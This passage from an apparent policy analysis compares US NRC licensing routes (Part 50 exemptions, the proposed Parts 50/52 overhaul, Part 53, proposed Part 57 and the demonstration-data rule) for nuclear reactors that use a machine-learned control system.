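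The expected savings are large enough to tempt some companies anyway. A draft NRC analysis from 2023, before the final rule, estimated that the agency and a single applicant would together save $53.6 million to $68.2 million. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, advises developers to choose a licensing route based on the maturity of the project, the type of reactor and their tolerance for regulatory uncertainty. A learned controller adds more uncertainty, so a cautious developer may not want to propose one in an application under a new rule.

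### Exemptions under Part 50

The NRC can exempt an applicant from a Part 50 requirement if the law allows it, the exemption creates no undue risk, and special circumstances justify it. One such circumstance is that the requirement would not serve its purpose at the plant. A developer could argue, for instance, that requiring a minimum crew serves no purpose at a reactor that needs no operator in an accident.

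A learned load-following controller would probably need several exemptions. Section 50.54 sets minimum crews and requires a licensed operator at the controls whenever the reactor is running. It also forbids anyone to operate other apparatus that may affect the reactor's power without that operator's knowledge and consent. A grid company's software could hardly raise and lower the output under these rules unless somebody approved each change.

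Exemptions let an applicant argue only about the requirements that cause trouble and keep the familiar rules for everything else. But every applicant has to make the argument again for its own plant, even if an earlier success helps. The NRC said a main benefit of Part 53 is that applicants no longer need exemptions from requirements written for water-cooled reactors. This saves less technical work than it seems to. For example, an applicant who wants fewer operators has to show that the plant is safe with fewer, whether it seeks an exemption or applies under Part 53.

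### The proposed overhaul of Parts 50 and 52

In early July 2026, the NRC proposed to change much of this at once. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports that the proposal is 553 pages long and may be the agency's most consequential licensing overhaul in a generation. The public had 45 days to comment.

The most important proposals for automated controls are new sections 50.220 and 52.220. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, they would let applicants and existing licensees replace prescriptive requirements with their own risk-informed or performance-based criteria. The proposal would also allow deviations from the general design criteria without an exemption.

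If the designer of a water-cooled reactor wants a learned controller to share more equipment with the protection system than Criterion 24 permits, the designer currently needs an exemption. Under the proposal, the designer could instead justify the deviation in the application, much as a Part 53 applicant would. The NRC's policy on digital common-cause failure would still apply, so NRC staff would ask what happens when the shared equipment fails.

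A proposed change to Criterion 28 would also affect controllers that move rods or drums. The NRC would drop the requirement to analyse the ejection or fall of a control rod and let applicants propose a different design-basis accident for these systems. This could improve the analysis if the applicant picks the worst thing a faulty controller could do, such as turning all the drums outward together, or weaken it if the applicant picks something milder.

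The NRC also proposes to let applicants request alternatives to everything in section 50.55a. The wider scope would not help a developer of a learned trip system, because applicants can already request alternatives to paragraph (h), which contains IEEE 603.

The proposed Appendix T might help more. Applicants who meet certain conditions could use it in place of the Appendix B quality assurance criteria. It would scale quality requirements to each item's contribution to safety and risk, use terms and methods from other industries, and remove NRC oversight of suppliers where appropriate. A machine-learning company that has never sold to a nuclear plant would probably find this easier to work with. But a supplier outside NRC oversight might keep fewer quality records, which are some of the best evidence a reviewer has about a model's training data.

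The overhaul would matter most to existing reactors. Part 53 does little for them, and in *New Regulatory Frameworks* (2026), Jon Facemire of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) describes the path from Part 50 or 52 to Part 53 as unclear. An operator who wants a learned controller at an old plant would therefore find section 50.220 more useful than anything in Part 53.

### A separate rule for microreactors

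The NRC announced its proposed Part 57 on 24 April 2026 and published it on 1 May. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* explains that the agency considered building on an existing part instead, but rejected Parts 50 and 52 because they were written for large water-cooled reactors, and Part 53 because it also has to cover large and complex designs. Part 57 would focus on small, low-risk reactors that companies build in quantity.

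To qualify, a reactor could contain no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium, and an accident could expose a person outside the site to no more than 1 rem. The Part 53 limit for design-basis accidents is 25 rem. Facemire's slides describe two ways to show that a reactor meets the 1 rem limit. The applicant can assume a worst-case release, called the maximum hypothetical accident, or use risk arguments to justify a less severe maximum credible accident. Neither method would require a PRA.

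The first method amounts to a bounding argument for the whole plant. The NRC refused to accept such a calculation as the sole basis for a Part 53 application, but it could be enough under Part 57. Reviewers do not need to know how often a learned controller fails if the worst assumed release gives nobody more than 1 rem and is worse than anything the controller could cause.

The second method is less safe for a plant with a learned controller because someone has to decide which accidents are credible. Engineers might dismiss the simultaneous withdrawal of every control drum if each drum had its own motor and simple controller, but that accident is much harder to dismiss when one trained model commands all the drums.

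Part 57 would permit autonomous operation for reactors that don't need operator action, and remote operation for suitable designs. The plant would need features for remote monitoring. Part 57 may allow more freedom than Part 53, which still requires a licensed person. How much more depends on guidance that the NRC has not yet written. To develop it, the NRC asked companies in the proposal how they intended to use remote and autonomous operation.

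Companies that build many identical reactors could also gather evidence much faster. If a hundred reactors all ran the same frozen model and met a realistic mix of conditions, 18 months without a dangerous mistake would be enough to show that each copy makes one at most once in 50 years. But if each copy made a dangerous mistake once in 50 years, there would be two a year across the fleet, and a rare condition that the developer had overlooked could affect many sites.

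Facemire expects a first Part 57 licence to take six to nine months and later ones only weeks, but the company must settle its design and operating programmes beforehand to achieve this. He rates the tolerance for design changes during deployment as low. That would be awkward for a developer who expects to keep improving a controller while the reactors are being installed.

In June, Facemire thought Part 57 might be available as early as November. When the NRC issued its rule on demonstration reactors in October, it still described Part 57 as a proposal.

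| Route | Status | Staffing | Digital standards and quality | Risk analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts 50 and 52 now | In force | Minimum crew, with an operator at the controls, unless the NRC grants exemptions | IEEE 603 and Appendix B for safety systems | Mainly deterministic, with PRA as a complement; NEI 18-04 is optional |
| Parts 50 and 52 after the overhaul | Proposed July 2026 | Staffing is not among the main changes | Same standards, with more room for alternatives and an optional Appendix T | Optional risk-informed criteria in place of prescriptive ones |
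| Part 53 | In force since 29 April 2026 | The applicant's own plan; a licensed person may be off site | NRC-accepted standards and Appendix B for SR equipment | PRA, SRE or both |
| Part 57 | Proposed May 2026 | Remote or autonomous operation for suitable designs | More use of commercial standards; quality rules modelled on research reactors | Worst-case or maximum credible accident, without a PRA |

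### Can a demonstration reactor supply the evidence?

A developer using any of these routes still needs proof that its equipment works. On 22 October 2026, the NRC finalised a rule that may provide some of that proof, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (Patel, 2026). The rule covers designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) has authorised and tested. A commercial applicant may cite that authorisation to help show that its design performs its safety functions.

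The rule adds section 50.43(f) for applicants under Parts 50 and 52 and amends section 53.440(a)(1), which sets out the duty of proof under Part 53. The rule takes effect 30 days after publication in the Federal Register. Staff guidance took effect on 23 November, but it is voluntary and covers only selected areas, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026).

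The executive order behind the rule directs the NRC to focus on new risks rather than revisit those the other department has already addressed. Hale reports that the agency will build on the earlier evidence but evaluate each commercial project independently. The applicant must therefore address any changes, including those to the design, its functions, the hazards, the site and the assumptions behind the safety case.

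A learned controller could fail to meet several of these. The developer may have retrained it since the demonstration. The commercial plant may follow the grid's demand all day, whereas the demonstration reactor ran mostly at steady power. The NEI asked the NRC to focus its reviews on "material differences" from the earlier authorisation, and an applicant might argue that a little retraining is not material, but that would be hard to accept without new tests.

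The reason for the original authorisation also matters. If the Department of Energy allowed an experiment because independent equipment could contain the controller, as at Purdue's PUR-1, its approval is evidence about that equipment but very little evidence about the model.

Short operating time also limits the evidence a demonstration reactor can provide. Suppose one runs a frozen controller for two years without a dangerous mistake. The developer could claim, at 95 per cent confidence, only that such mistakes happen less than 1.5 times a year on average. If the controller also made 2,000 ordinary power changes without a failure, the developer could claim a failure rate below about 1 in 670 for similar changes. That is useful for load following, but a reviewer could learn little from it about rare accidents.

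The demonstration is probably more valuable for checking the simulator. Measurements from a few deliberate transients would make simulated tests more credible for every later version of the model. The developer could also give the reactor the worst commands that the limiter permits and see whether it stays within safe temperatures. One such test supports a bounding argument more strongly than months of good performance by the controller.

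Data from military reactors could also support a commercial application for the same design. Perkins Coie's *NRC Proposes Accelerated Licensing Pathway for DOE and DOW Authorized Reactor Designs* (2026), which describes the proposed version of the rule, notes that the Army and Air Force have invited bids for microreactors.

### Supporters and critics of Part 53

In March 2025, before the final rule, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Stakeholder Consensus on Proposed Part 53 Major Topics* reported "broad consensus among engaged stakeholders" on the main topics that the NRC should revise. The Alliance's own requests included alternatives to a compulsory PRA, and the final rule allows them.

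The NEI calls the result "Mostly positive". Facemire says Part 53 offers the benefits of the NEI 18-04 method with fewer technical specifications and no need for exemptions, permits remote operation, and should save companies a lot of money through generally licensed operators. But he advises applicants who need certainty soon to avoid it, because its predictability depends on PRAs and guidance that are still maturing. Guidance on systematic risk evaluations was still an early draft in June. None of the titles in his list of forthcoming guidance concerns AI or digital controls.

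The NEI is still unhappy that the NRC refused to allow more flexibility on defence in depth. The NRC was probably right to refuse it for learned components, because their failures are unusually hard to predict.

Critics on the other side, such as the Union of Concerned Scientists, think Part 53 requires too little. The Union wanted full-scale prototype tests. The October rule does not require them, but it makes them more attractive because a company can now reuse the results.

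Some of the changes that Facemire welcomes would worry the same critics. Part 53 dropped a proposed requirement to assess aircraft impacts and the design requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". It also allows plants in populated areas if an assessment compares the risks and benefits to society, a change he calls a "Big win!". The 25 rem limit gives each person the same protection wherever the plant is, but the total harm from an accident grows with the number of people nearby.

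The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended a proposal to remove the "reasonably achievable" standard from the agency's other rules as well. In an opinion piece that Nucleation Capital reposted in September, he argues that the dose limits would stay the same and that clear thresholds are better than an open-ended duty to reduce exposure. His argument is fair for routine doses, which a company can measure. It is less convincing for accidents involving a learned component, where the company has to predict the dose and may not know which mistakes the component will make. An extra margin gives some protection against unpredicted mistakes.
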